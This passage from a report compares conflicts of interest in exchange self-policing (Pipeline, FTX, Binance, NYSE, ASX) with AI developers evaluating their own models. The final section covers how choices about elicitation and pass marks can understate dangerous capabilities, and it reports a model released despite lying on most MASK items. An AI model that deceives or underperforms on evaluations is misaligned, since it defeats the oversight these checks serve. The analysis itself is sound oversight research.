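Suppose a trader deposits $10 million and takes a $100 million position in a coin. If the coin falls by 8%, the trader has lost $8 million, and the exchange sells the position while $2 million of the deposit remains. A trader exempt from liquidation can keep the position. If the coin falls by 30%, the loss is $30 million, and somebody else has to cover $20 million of it. If the trader also has a credit line at the exchange, it can keep withdrawing money after its account is empty. Unless the exchange has enough of its own capital, that money comes from other customers'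 deposits.

FTX gave both privileges to Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. These privileges were much more dangerous to customers than Pipeline's data link. A fund that traded with Pipeline's affiliate might get a worse price, but FTX's customers could lose money they had on deposit even if they never traded with Alameda.

Journalists published details of Alameda's balance sheet in November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them all, and it filed for bankruptcy that month. A year later a federal jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX is the only one of the three cases in which prosecutors had to prove their accusations at trial.

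### Lenient enforcement at Pipeline and Binance

In 2008 Pipeline's founder told the sales staff that the company had to suspend somebody about twice a year for behaviour that harmed other customers. Managers had no fixed criteria and generally relied on the 20-minute measure. But the SEC found that Pipeline never limited or ended its affiliate's access. Pipeline also refused the data link to at least one outside dealer, fearing that the dealer would use it to trade in ways that hurt customers, but did not apply the same caution to its own affiliate.

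The Binance case concerns a much larger operator, and much less of it is settled. The CFTC sued Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, in March 2023, alleging that Binance traded on its own exchange through about 300 "house accounts" that Zhao owned directly or indirectly. Blockworks' *FTX Flashback?* reported that the CFTC singled out two of his trading companies, Merit Peak and Sigma Chain, which acted as market makers on the exchange. Blockworks saw a resemblance to FTX, but noted that the CFTC had not accused Binance of passing funds to these firms the way FTX passed funds to Alameda. The news site Forkast reported that the CFTC also alleged that Binance did not tell customers about this trading and refused to answer subpoenas about it.

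Binance and Zhao settled that December. Under the CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), Binance had to give up $1.35 billion of gains and pay a penalty of the same size, with credit for some of what it paid in a related criminal case. Zhao had to pay $150 million. But the court's findings of fact concern Binance serving American customers without registering with the CFTC. They do not mention the house accounts, so the charge that Binance traded secretly against its customers remains an allegation. The settlement bars Binance and Zhao from publicly denying any allegation in the complaint, so their silence since then is not an admission.

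The findings do show how Binance enforced its rules against customers it valued. In June 2019 it announced that it could not serve Americans, but seven months later they still made up about 20% of its customers. For a time its main barrier was a pop-up window where users could click a button to say they were not American. Its staff helped important American clients open new accounts under other names, and by October 2020 they had a written policy for doing so that preserved the client's bonuses and withdrawal limits.

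This is leniency towards customers, which is a different conflict of interest from favouring an affiliate. Still, it is hard to believe that the same staff would have strictly policed their chief executive's accounts.

### Did compliance staff find any of these conflicts?

The operator's compliance staff is not known to have exposed the problem in any of the three cases. The SEC has not explained how it learned of Pipeline's affiliate. In its announcement of the case, *Alternative Trading System Agrees to Settle Charges That It Failed to Disclose* (2011), the SEC credits its New York office with the investigation. Journalists and a rush of withdrawals exposed the problem at FTX, and the CFTC's lawsuit exposed it at Binance.

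Senior managers had made these arrangements, so compliance staff could hardly have "found" them. Pipeline's founder and chairman helped design the affiliate's bonus system. In June 2009, Pipeline's compliance officer sent every customer a letter promising that affiliates received no preferential treatment and that "all Pipeline subscribers are treated equally". The SEC found that this was untrue, but did not say whether the officer knew. Binance's former chief compliance officer, Samuel Lim, was a defendant in the CFTC's case.

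All three cases went badly enough to attract a regulator or a prosecutor. If a compliance officer elsewhere persuaded a company to remove an affiliate's data link, the public would probably never hear of it, so these cases can't show how often internal staff succeed. They do show that compliance staff are a weak safeguard when their superiors own the affiliate or rely on it. Later reforms tried to address this problem by separating regulatory staff from the business.

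### The trading arms of prediction markets

The same question has come up again in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events such as elections, sports results or the weather. A contract typically pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In the United States, the CFTC regulates exchanges that offer these contracts. Kalshi, Polymarket and Crypto.com are among the largest platforms. In *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* (2026), Yang reported that regulators were looking into such companies' trading operations. Kalshi, for example, set up an affiliate called Kalshi Trading to make markets on its exchange.

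The defence of affiliate trading is that a new market needs someone willing to trade. This is a strong argument for prediction markets, because they can list many contracts and most people will ignore most of them. Wilkins (2026), in *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi*, described a Kalshi contract on November's rainfall in Los Angeles that had attracted $28,000 of trading by November 11. An outside trading firm may not quote prices in such a small market. Without quotes, a customer who wants to bet on rain may have to wait for someone who wants to bet against it.

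Pipeline's managers created their affiliate for the same reason. According to an internal memo in 2004, it would help "early Pipeline adopters". But five years after the launch, the affiliate's average share of the volume was still about 80%. Pipeline may have been unusually unsuccessful, but an operator that says its trading arm exists to get the market started should be able to show that the arm's share falls as customers arrive.

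Critics worry that the operator profits from its customers' losses while controlling the market in which they lose. An exchange sees orders, knows who placed them, chooses what to list, and writes the terms that decide who wins. A prediction market has unusual freedom to do this because it can certify for itself that a new contract complies with the law. At a CFTC advisory meeting in August 2026, Terry Duffy, who heads the large futures exchange company CME, complained that CME's proposed contracts on computing capacity were still under review while Kalshi could list a wide range of contracts this way. He also warned that manipulators and people with privileged information could exploit some prediction markets, as PYMNTS's *CFTC Roundtable Exposes Regulatory Rift Over Prediction-Market Risks* (2026) reported. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara responded by asking whether CME had ever had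 a problem with manipulation. Duffy has an interest in the warning because CME competes with Kalshi, but he may still be right.

An affiliate does not automatically break the law in these markets by trading on better information. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule creates no general duty to disclose private information that could move a price. Trading on such information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An exchange that passed customers' confidential orders to its affiliate might well breach such a duty. It is less clear that the rule would cover an exchange that gave its affiliate a faster data feed without promising equal treatment. Pipeline got into trouble largely because it had made such promises.

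Federal law also requires futures exchanges to have rules that minimise conflicts of interest in their own decision-making. This duty is broad, and its value depends on how hard the CFTC enforces it. Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that the industry has overwhelmed the agency, citing a *New York Times* investigation that found the CFTC had shrunk its workforce and forced out career officials. He objects in particular to a rule the agency proposed in June 2026 that would treat a contract as approved if the CFTC failed to review it. He warns that a later CFTC could find such approvals difficult to undo.

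The CFTC has acted on other questions. In October 2026 it proposed rules confirming its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, which it wants to keep states from regulating, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. In November it warned Kalshi of likely charges for allegedly offering dozens of products without notifying the agency. Kalshi called this a procedural error involving a handful of contracts, many of them not yet live.

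A data reporting rule comes closest to addressing affiliate trading. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reported that from 29 January 2027 event contracts will come under the reporting system used for futures, and exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities. These records would not by themselves limit what an affiliate may do, but they should make it possible to separate its trades from everyone else's and calculate how often customers trade against it.

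### Which remedies would have helped?

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, and Pipeline shows how much its effect depends on the details. Most of Pipeline's customer agreements said, truthfully, that unnamed affiliates might trade on the system, but they didn't reveal that an affiliate was on one side of most trades. Less than four weeks after the SEC published the facts in October 2011, Pipeline said that a majority of its clients were uncomfortable trading while the affiliate had access. It cut the affiliate off and announced that it would sell it, according to Mondo Visione's *Pipeline Ends Affiliate's Role In Block Market, Will Divest* (2011). By then, the founder and the chairman had resigned, as Institutional Investor's *Pipeline Financial Chairman, CEO Exit* (2011) reported.

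This fits Reiffen and Robe's argument that customers will punish an exchange that fails to protect them, provided they can see what it is doing. Pipeline knew that full disclosure could drive customers away, which shows why an operator may not volunteer the facts. A useful disclosure rule would therefore require specific figures, such as the affiliate's profits and share of trading, and require someone outside the company to check them.

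Information barriers are meant to keep an affiliate's traders from seeing other customers' orders. For most of its existence, Pipeline's affiliate worked on a different floor of the same building. But until the spring of 2006, the research director who had designed the trading system also managed the affiliate, traded for it, and had access to customers' names and orders. He usually received the details only after the trades, and the SEC said he was not trying to take advantage of customers. Even after he left the affiliate, he and the founder sometimes gave its traders hints about who was behind an order.

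A barrier between two groups of employees also doesn't constrain an owner who controls both. Bankman-Fried owned FTX and Alameda, and Zhao allegedly owned the house accounts as well as the exchange. Such a barrier would not have stopped Pipeline from adjusting its minimum order sizes to suit its affiliate either, because that required no confidential information about anyone's orders.

A promise of equal terms goes further, since it covers exemptions and technical privileges as well as information. But Pipeline made this promise repeatedly and broke it. Such a rule needs a test that an outsider can apply, and Pipeline's refusal to give an outside dealer the data link suggests one. An affiliate should not have any privilege that the operator would refuse to an unrelated firm in the same business. Applied honestly, this test would also have ruled out Alameda's exemption from liquidation, because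 no exchange could safely offer that to every trading firm that asked.

Outside surveillance of the affiliate would directly address lenient enforcement. The SEC took this approach with the Pacific Exchange, which it did not allow to be the main examiner of its affiliated broker, Wave Securities. None of the three operators here had a comparable arrangement for its affiliate, so their cases show the need for one but not that it works. An outside examiner who relies on the operator to identify its affiliates may still miss an important one. Pipeline was registered with the SEC and had to name any entity involved in running its system, but it left its affiliate out of its filings until March 2010. Independent data on who is trading is therefore valuable.

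An outright ban is the only one of these remedies that removes the motive as well as the opportunity, but it is also the only one that removes the affiliate's trading. When Pipeline cut off its affiliate, it apologised to the clients who had been happy to trade with the affiliate. An exchange can pay unrelated firms to make markets instead, though a firm that provides most of the trading may become a customer that the exchange is afraid to discipline. A compromise would be to let an affiliate trade only while a market is new, or only up to a fixed share of the volume. Pipeline's affiliate would have failed either condition, since it still had about 80% of the volume after five years.

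## Which reforms of exchange self-policing worked?

When an exchange fails to police its market, the usual remedy is to change who employs, pays or supervises its enforcement staff. The clearest measured gain from such a change came in Australia, where investigations began about twice as fast after a government agency took over surveillance from the exchange. American exchanges put more money and staff into enforcement after their scandals, but public scrutiny might have led them to do so under any structure. No published study seems to isolate the effect of a single reform. Most of the evidence is before-and-after figures, often from the organisations whose work they measure.

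The reforms follow four designs, which leave the exchange with different amounts of control over its enforcers:

| Design | Who hires and pays the enforcers | Who can get rid of them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit in the same group | The unit, with the group's money | The unit's board and, above it, the parent's | NASD Regulation, from 1996 |
| Independent directors overseeing regulation | The exchange, with outside directors overseeing budget and pay | The exchange, under the same directors | NYSE, from 2003 |
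| Outside contractor | The contractor, under an agreement with the exchange | The contractor can dismiss its staff, and the exchange can drop the contractor | FINRA's surveillance of the NYSE, from 2010 |
| Transfer to government | A public agency | The agency | Australia, from 2010 |

### Nasdaq dealers and the missing eighths

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers could quote share prices in eighths of a dollar. For many shares they used only the even eighths, such as $20.00 and $20.25, and never $20.125. This kept the gap between the best buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been 12.5 cents.

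The Justice Department brought an antitrust case over a pricing convention among dealers, which it explained in a Federal Register notice. A dealer whose buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart had to quote them in even eighths of a dollar. To quote an odd eighth, he first had to narrow that gap, which made his trading riskier. The SEC's 1996 report found that some dealers harassed or refused to trade with those who broke the convention. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had ever expressly agreed to it.

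The NASD, Nasdaq's owner and regulator, had evidence of the convention by 1990 but did not investigate it properly. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz drew public attention to it in the spring of 1994, and the SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn.

The NASD's structure gave the dealers their influence over it. Member firms held a majority on its board. Local committees elected by the members decided whether to bring charges, heard the cases and chose which firms to admit. Another committee, which mainly represented dealers, developed Nasdaq's trading rules.

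In November 1994 the NASD asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review this structure. On its advice, the NASD placed regulation in one subsidiary, NASD Regulation, and the Nasdaq market in another. Each subsidiary's board had equal numbers of industry and outside directors, and outsiders gained a majority on the parent's board. In August 1996 the SEC announced a settlement that added professional hearing officers for disciplinary cases and an internal audit office that answered only to the parent's board. Instead of paying a fine, the NASD promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement and surveillance over five years. NASD Regulation's board approved a 7% increase in staff.

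Both subsidiaries still belonged to the NASD, so the same group still funded the enforcers. The main change was who supervised them. By 2004 the NASD's regulatory arm had 2,384 employees and a $564 million budget, and it brought 1,396 enforcement actions that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For NYSE Unit, It's Get Tough or Get Out*. Without comparable figures from before 1996, it is unclear from these numbers what the split achieved. Dealers' use of odd eighths would also be a poor test, because American share prices moved to sixteenths in the late 1990s and to cents in 2001.

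### Trading ahead at the New York Stock Exchange

On the NYSE's trading floor, a specialist managed the market in each stock. When one customer's buy order could be matched with another's sell order, the specialist was supposed to pair them and stay out of the trade. Some specialists instead bought from the seller at, say, $20.00, sold to the buyer at $20.05, and kept the five cents. Sometimes a specialist filled only one of the two orders himself and left the other customer with a worse price. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) found that such trading at all seven specialist firms cost customers more than $158 million between 1999 and 2003.

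The NYSE had software to catch these trades, but its settings missed most of them. It produced an alert only if the customer's order had been visible for 90 seconds, later cut to 60, and only if the specialist's quoted buying and selling prices were at least 6.25 cents apart. The NYSE kept the price threshold for nearly a year and a half after shares began trading in cents. Analysts then generally reviewed one randomly chosen day a month for each firm. From 1999 to 2002, this system produced the following results:

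| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | Nearly 4,000 |
| Alerts that analysts referred for investigation | About 200 |
| Warning letters | 6 |
| Fines | 24, totalling about $17,500 |
| Referrals for formal discipline | 0 |

The analysts thought about 75% of the alerts they reviewed were probably violations. Customers lost roughly $9,000 for every dollar of these fines. One firm was fined in 1996 for 28 violations, cautioned in 1998 for 24 more, and fined $1,000 in 1999 for another 30. By Reiffen and Robe's formula, both the inspection rate and the penalty were far too low to make honesty profitable.

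Unlike the compliance staff in the affiliate cases, the NYSE's internal auditors are known to have reported weaknesses, but they could not make anyone fix them. In 1996 they recommended generating a full week of alerts before choosing a day to review. The surveillance department agreed but did not do so until June 2002. In 1999 the auditors also warned that a 90-second delay would help dishonest specialists escape notice.

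The SEC had already tried to improve the NYSE's self-policing without changing its structure. In June 1999, it found that the NYSE had failed for years to stop illegal trading by independent floor brokers, and ordered it to watch everyone on the floor more closely. The NYSE made some improvements, but abuses by a different group, the specialists, continued for years.

The NYSE's governance changed in 2003, after an outcry over the $187.5 million pay package of its chief executive, Richard Grasso. Until then, the chief executive had overseen the regulatory unit. Under rules that the SEC approved that December, every director except the chief executive had to be independent of management, member firms and listed companies. A new chief regulatory officer reported to the board, and a committee of directors oversaw the regulators' budget, pay and staffing. In 2006, the NYSE became a for-profit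 company by merging with Archipelago, an electronic exchange. Its regulatory arm, NYSE Regulation, became a separate subsidiary, and most of the subsidiary's directors had no ties to any other NYSE board (Austin 2010, *Government to the rescue*).

In April 2005 the SEC acted against the NYSE itself over the specialists. It did not fine the exchange, but required it to set aside $20 million for an outside auditor to examine its policing of the floor every two years until 2011. The NYSE hired and paid the auditor, but the SEC's staff could reject its choice. The auditor, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, sent its main reports to both. The SEC also required the exchange's chief regulatory officer to certify each year for five years that the exchange was complying with the order.

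The Los Angeles Times published figures for the first years of the new structure:

| NYSE's regulatory arm | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 598 | 656 | 680 |
| Budget | Not available | $258 million | $273 million |
| Fines | $13 million | $26 million | $13 million by August |
| Enforcement actions | 231 | 195 | 94 by August |

The staff grew by 14% in two years while the number of actions fell. NYSE officials said the investigation of the specialists had taken up much of their time and that they were pursuing bigger cases. One such case, against Morgan Stanley, brought in half of the fines in 2004. Without it, the total would have been the same as in 2003. Howard Wachtel, an economist who had written a history of the exchange, thought the NYSE was only responding to publicity and would relapse when the pressure eased.

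Any later decline in trading ahead would not prove that the new directors made the difference either, because the NYSE also agreed in the settlement to change its trading software to stop specialists from trading ahead of customers.

The SEC took action against the exchange again in 2014, and the NYSE paid $4.5 million to settle allegations that it had lacked or ignored rules on matters such as how traders connect their computers (Treasury & Risk, *SEC Making a Statement with NYSE Fine*, 2014). These allegations mainly concerned how the NYSE ran its own business. A regulatory unit can become stricter with members without getting better at policing the exchange that owns it.

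### The general rule the SEC proposed

In November 2004 the SEC proposed requiring every American SRO to adopt a structure like the NYSE's. Independent directors would hold a majority of board seats and every seat on the nominating, pay, audit and regulatory committees. Each SRO would have to separate its regulatory work from its business, and no member brokerage could own or vote more than 20% of it. SROs would also send the SEC quarterly and annual reports on their examinations, investigations and enforcement. These reports would have provided regular figures, now hard to find, for comparing one exchange's policing with another's.

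Markets Media's *SEC Raises Stakes in Self-Regulation* reported that several trading organisations objected to the proposed requirements. When the SEC asked more broadly about changing the whole system, the NYSE answered that recent reforms and some improvements would be better than a "radical rearchitecture".

The SEC does not appear to have adopted the package. It continued to approve changes at individual organisations, including the NYSE's merger in 2006 and new by-laws for the NASD in 2007. In July 2006, the CFTC proposed something similar for futures exchanges, recommending that a committee of only public directors oversee each exchange's regulatory work.

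How much independent directors improve enforcement depends largely on who chooses them. IOSCO noted that in some countries shareholders elect them, and they owe the shareholders the same duties as any other director. Such directors may have no ties to management and still want the exchange to save money on enforcement. India limited brokers to a quarter of the seats on an exchange's board and had the securities regulator appoint another quarter. This gave the regulator, which had no duty to the exchange's owners, a say in choosing the board but not control of it.

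### FINRA as a hired regulator

FINRA opened in July 2007, when the NASD and the NYSE combined their regulation of brokerage firms. The main aim was efficiency. *NYSE Returns to the Regulatory Beat* (Kern and Bosch, 2016) recounts that many firms belonged to both organisations and had grown tired of answering to two regulators with two rulebooks.

The NYSE gave up its regulatory work to FINRA in stages, partly through a plan approved by the SEC and partly by contract. In 2007 the SEC approved the plan, which made FINRA responsible for enforcing the rules it shared with the NYSE. In June 2010 the NYSE signed a contract for FINRA to take over surveillance and enforcement on the NYSE's own market. In 2011 an amendment to the plan made FINRA responsible for investigating insider trading.

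The difference between the routes mattered when the contract ended. In October 2014 the NYSE announced that it would stop using FINRA for this work after 2015, and in January 2016 it took back surveillance, investigation and enforcement on its own markets. FINRA kept the work that the SEC's orders had assigned to it, including insider trading, and continued to examine brokerage firms. A contractor's staff may be independent of the exchange from day to day, but the exchange can take the work away if it dislikes how the contractor does it. Nothing suggests that the NYSE ended the contract because FINRA had been too strict. The NYSE said it took the work back because its own staff had more expertise, were closer to the market and could detect problems earlier.

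The new arrangement also split power over individual cases between the NYSE and FINRA. A committee of the NYSE's chief regulatory officer and two senior regulatory staff decides whether to authorise charges or a settlement, even in insider-trading cases that FINRA investigates. If a firm contests the charges, a panel led by a FINRA hearing officer hears the case. Appeals go to the NYSE's board and then to the SEC.

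FINRA's one clear advantage as a contractor was that it could watch trading on several exchanges at once, while Cumming and Johan's survey suggests that exchanges pay less attention to abuses that span markets. FINRA kept this cross-market surveillance after 2016. Nobody appears to have compared the number of cases, the fines or the speed of detection before and after the NYSE took back its share of the work, so it is unclear whether FINRA policed the NYSE better than the exchange did itself.

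### Untrained investigators at the CBOE

The Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) kept its policing in an internal division. In June 2013 it agreed to pay $6 million, the SEC's first financial penalty against an exchange for failures of regulatory oversight. Earlier financial penalties had concerned the business side of exchanges.

The case involved short selling, in which a trader sells shares he does not own and has to obtain them for the buyer. If the shares had not arrived after three days, a federal rule required the brokerage firm to buy or borrow them by the next morning. After the CBOE moved enforcement of this rule to another department in 2008, its surveillance led to no action against any firm. The investigators had received no formal training, the exchange had never made sure they read the rule, and they did not understand what counted as a failure to deliver.

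In February 2009 the CBOE received a complaint about a customer's trading at a member firm. The Japan Times' *SEC fines Chicago exchange for regulatory lapses* (2013) identified the firm as optionsXpress, part of the Charles Schwab group. The CBOE closed the case that year. When the SEC began its own investigation in December, the CBOE failed to provide information the SEC had requested. Although the law required the CBOE to police the firm, it also edited the firm's written defence to the SEC, and some of its edits were inaccurate and misleading.

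The CBOE responded by hiring a chief compliance officer and two deputy chief regulatory officers, expanding the regulatory budget and staff, and making training compulsory. It also reviewed the regulatory division's independence, but it still employed the enforcement staff. The reform is hard to judge because the SEC's announcement didn't say how much money or how many staff were added. Training might well have taught the investigators what they didn't know, but it would have done less to reduce the CBOE's willingness to take a member's side.

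### Australia's transfer to the government

In 2006 the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) moved its policing into a separate subsidiary, ASX Markets Supervision, whose head reported to both the subsidiary's board and the parent's. The subsidiary had 110 staff in the year to June 2009. Austin considered the arrangement only "a veneer of independence", because a listed company still controlled and funded the subsidiary.

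In August 2009, the Australian government announced that a public agency, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), would take over the ASX's job of watching trading and supervising brokers. The government expected new trading venues to compete with the ASX, which would then have been supervising firms that owned or used its rivals. ASIC took over on 1 August 2010, and 23 ASX employees moved to the agency. No scandal had led to the change. ASIC's assessment of the ASX for 2009, published a few months after the takeover, found the exchange's supervision and handling of conflicts adequate for the eighth year in a row, according to Mondo Visione's *ASIC Market Assessment Report Of ASX* (2010). The transfer therefore doesn't show what happens when a government replaces an exchange that polices badly.

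Reports by ASX in 2009 and ASIC in 2011 allow a rough comparison of the work before and after:

| Monthly average | ASX, July–September 2009 | ASIC, August–December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance alerts | 6,371 | 5,702 |
| Trading matters sent for investigation | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Of these, suspected insider trading | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The ASX sent its cases to ASIC, whereas ASIC's surveillance staff sent theirs to colleagues, so the two may have used different thresholds for referral. The periods compared are also short. Still, there is no sign that ASIC, the public agency, immediately found many suspicious trades that the exchange had been ignoring.

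ASIC also reported ten enforcement outcomes in those five months, compared with three in the same months of 2009. The transfer of surveillance to ASIC cannot have produced these ten cases, because all of the investigations had started before it.

There is better evidence that investigations began sooner. Before 2010, more than three months passed between the discovery of suspected misconduct and the start of a formal investigation. In 2015, ASIC put the new figure at six weeks. Under the old system, ASX staff did the early work and then passed a case to ASIC, and the handover took time. A quicker start gives suspects less opportunity to destroy evidence.

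Combining surveillance and investigation probably explains much of the gain. The better surveillance software that ASIC installed in 2013 could also explain it, but in its first five months, while still using the SMARTS surveillance system, ASIC sent 14 of 17 trading cases for investigation within 60 days, nine of them within 30.

In the same 2015 account, ASIC reported more successful market cases than in the five years before the transfer, despite a 15% cut in the relevant enforcement staff. Its disciplinary panel had issued 37 penalty notices since September 2011, totalling A$2.3 million, an average of about A$62,000. But ASIC had an interest in presenting the change as a success, and it gave no equivalent figure for penalties under the ASX.

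Even this transfer was partial, because the ASX still enforces its own operating rules and supervises its listed companies, although they pay it fees. Capital Brief's *ASX made 20 ASIC referrals in last nine months* reported that the exchange referred 20 suspected significant breaches to ASIC in the nine months to March 2026. Huang and colleagues' finding that listed companies' accounts are worse where regulators are weak concerns the supervision of listed companies, which the ASX kept.

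Comparisons between countries do not show which arrangement is best either. Austin describes two lines of research that reached opposite conclusions about public enforcement. Rafael La Porta and colleagues compared securities laws in 49 countries and found little evidence that a regulator's powers helped stock markets. But they measured the powers regulators had on paper, not how often regulators used them. Howell Jackson and Mark Roe looked at regulators' staff and budgets instead, and found that countries with well-funded public enforcement tended to have stronger markets. Jackson cautioned that strong markets may create demand for better-funded regulators. Neither study tests what happens when policing moves from an exchange to a government.

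### The case for keeping regulation inside

Defenders of self-regulation still rely on the arguments about expertise and cost that persuaded Congress in 1934, and add that people close to a market can act faster. Keaveny's *In Defense of Market Self-Regulation* (2005) accepted that the American system needed reform but considered it the most practical choice. He pointed out that government regulators have similar faults. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, had accused the SEC of being too close to the securities industry, slow to uncover abuses and soft on offenders.

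Expertise is an advantage of self-policing if the exchange shares it with the people who do the policing. The CBOE did not share it, and some of the NYSE's investigators did not know how the specialists' order screens worked. Had they known, they might have doubted the firms' claims that the improper trades were accidents, because trading ahead took several more keystrokes than pairing two customers' orders. An agency can also hire experts from the exchange. In 2015, ASIC said that more than half of the staff who had come from the ASX still worked at ASIC. Austin warned that their knowledge would become outdated once they left the industry and that public-sector pay would make it harder to recruit replacements. She thought an independent SRO would also struggle to keep its knowledge current, so any reform that moves enforcers away from the business may lose some expertise.

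The argument about speed has less support in these cases. An exchange may see a suspicious trade first, but the NYSE took six years to adopt a simple change that its auditors had recommended. A private exchange also lacks some government powers, such as obtaining search warrants, so it has to refer the most serious cases to the government. Australia's gain came largely from removing the need for these referrals.

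Moving the exchanges' regulatory work to government would add a large public expense. In 2004 the regulatory arms of the NYSE and the NASD had a combined budget of $822 million. But a government can charge the industry for supervising it, as Australia did for ASIC's new surveillance technology. So cost is a stronger argument against funding regulation from general taxes than against public regulation itself.

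Richard Ketchum, who became the NYSE's chief regulator in 2004, argued for keeping more than one regulator, telling the Los Angeles Times that "two sets of eyes" and some rivalry between the NYSE and the NASD were probably healthy. He had been the NASD's second-ranking official in the mid-1990s, when others exposed the odd-eighths convention, and he accepted responsibility for missing it. A second regulator can catch what the first overlooks, but each can also use the other as an excuse. Austin thought the ASX and ASIC had long blamed each other for Australia's low number of prosecutions for insider trading and manipulation. After the transfer, ASIC could no longer blame the exchange for failing to spot suspicious trades.

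## Where can self-interest enter when developers test their own models?

AI developers in the United States seldom have an outside regulator to check their decisions to release models. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that these laws leave the checking to the companies. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records how AI companies change or break their safety policies.

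A release decision consists of many smaller judgements, and a company's interests can affect each of them without anyone lying. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals break into computer networks. Its framework requires extra safeguards if the model can complete at least 20 of 40 break-in tasks. Building the safeguards would take three months, during which the company could not sell the model.

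### Choosing the risks and the tests

The developer first decides which dangers to test for, which tasks to use, and whether an updated model needs new tests. New tests take time and may reveal a reason to delay release, so the developer has a commercial incentive to test less and reuse old results. Reuse can also be sensible, since many updates change little.

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety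 tests. A week after the release, it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That is plausible but unproven. If Google did run the further tests, the public may still have been protected during the week it went without information.

A developer can also test for too narrow a danger. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and objected that it left out a partial version of the danger, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research long before it can do all of it. By the autumn, METR was at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

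### Drawing out the model's abilities

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers didn't give it the right tools, clear instructions or enough attempts. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*.

In the example, suppose the model has a 15% chance of completing any task on each attempt, and that the testers count a task as complete if any attempt succeeds. With *n* attempts, the model completes on average a share of 1 − 0.85ⁿ of the tasks:

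| Attempts per task | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| 4 | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| 5 | 22 of 40 (56%) |

The limit is 20 tasks, so the company can expect to sell the model immediately if it allows four attempts, but not if it allows five. No scientific rule determines the right number of attempts. A patient criminal could try hundreds of times, while one who has to avoid detection might get only one chance.

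The developer gains from low scores on this kind of test but from high scores on the coding and mathematics benchmarks it advertises. An outsider could look for bias by comparing how many attempts, tools and staff hours the developer devotes to each.

Elicitation also takes time. News reports in 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing raised the concern that testers would miss abilities they would have found with a longer search. By 2026, more time alone would not have been enough, because models had become too capable for many of the tests. In August, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its judgement about automated research because its best internal tests no longer registered improvements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly wrote for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that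 the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Setting the pass mark

Developers choose the thresholds in their frameworks and can change them. In August 2025, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks this is backwards, because coding models often act with little supervision and losing control of them is arguably a greater risk.

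xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49%. Huang and colleagues treated an excess of company profits just above zero as a possible sign of adjusted accounts, and the same reasoning applies here. One score just under the limit could easily be luck. If many developers' scores clustered there, luck would be a poor explanation.

Competition also gives developers a reason to lower the pass mark. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others, much as in Caglio and Pescatori's model of competing exchanges.

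Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had let the company consider lowering those safeguards if another developer crossed such a threshold without equivalent measures. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

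Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a second reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. His account is the most direct evidence that a strict pass mark can distort the measurement, because he helped write the rules and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

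Both reasons deserve to be taken seriously. A pause by one company might do little for safety if the others carried on. But both reasons also favour Anthropic's business. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Gallagher also criticises how Anthropic responded to California's law. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding measures to them, so the state can enforce only vague promises while Anthropic's detailed ones remain voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would find little to fault, though a company may have good reasons not to make an experimental policy legally binding.

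### Reading an unclear result

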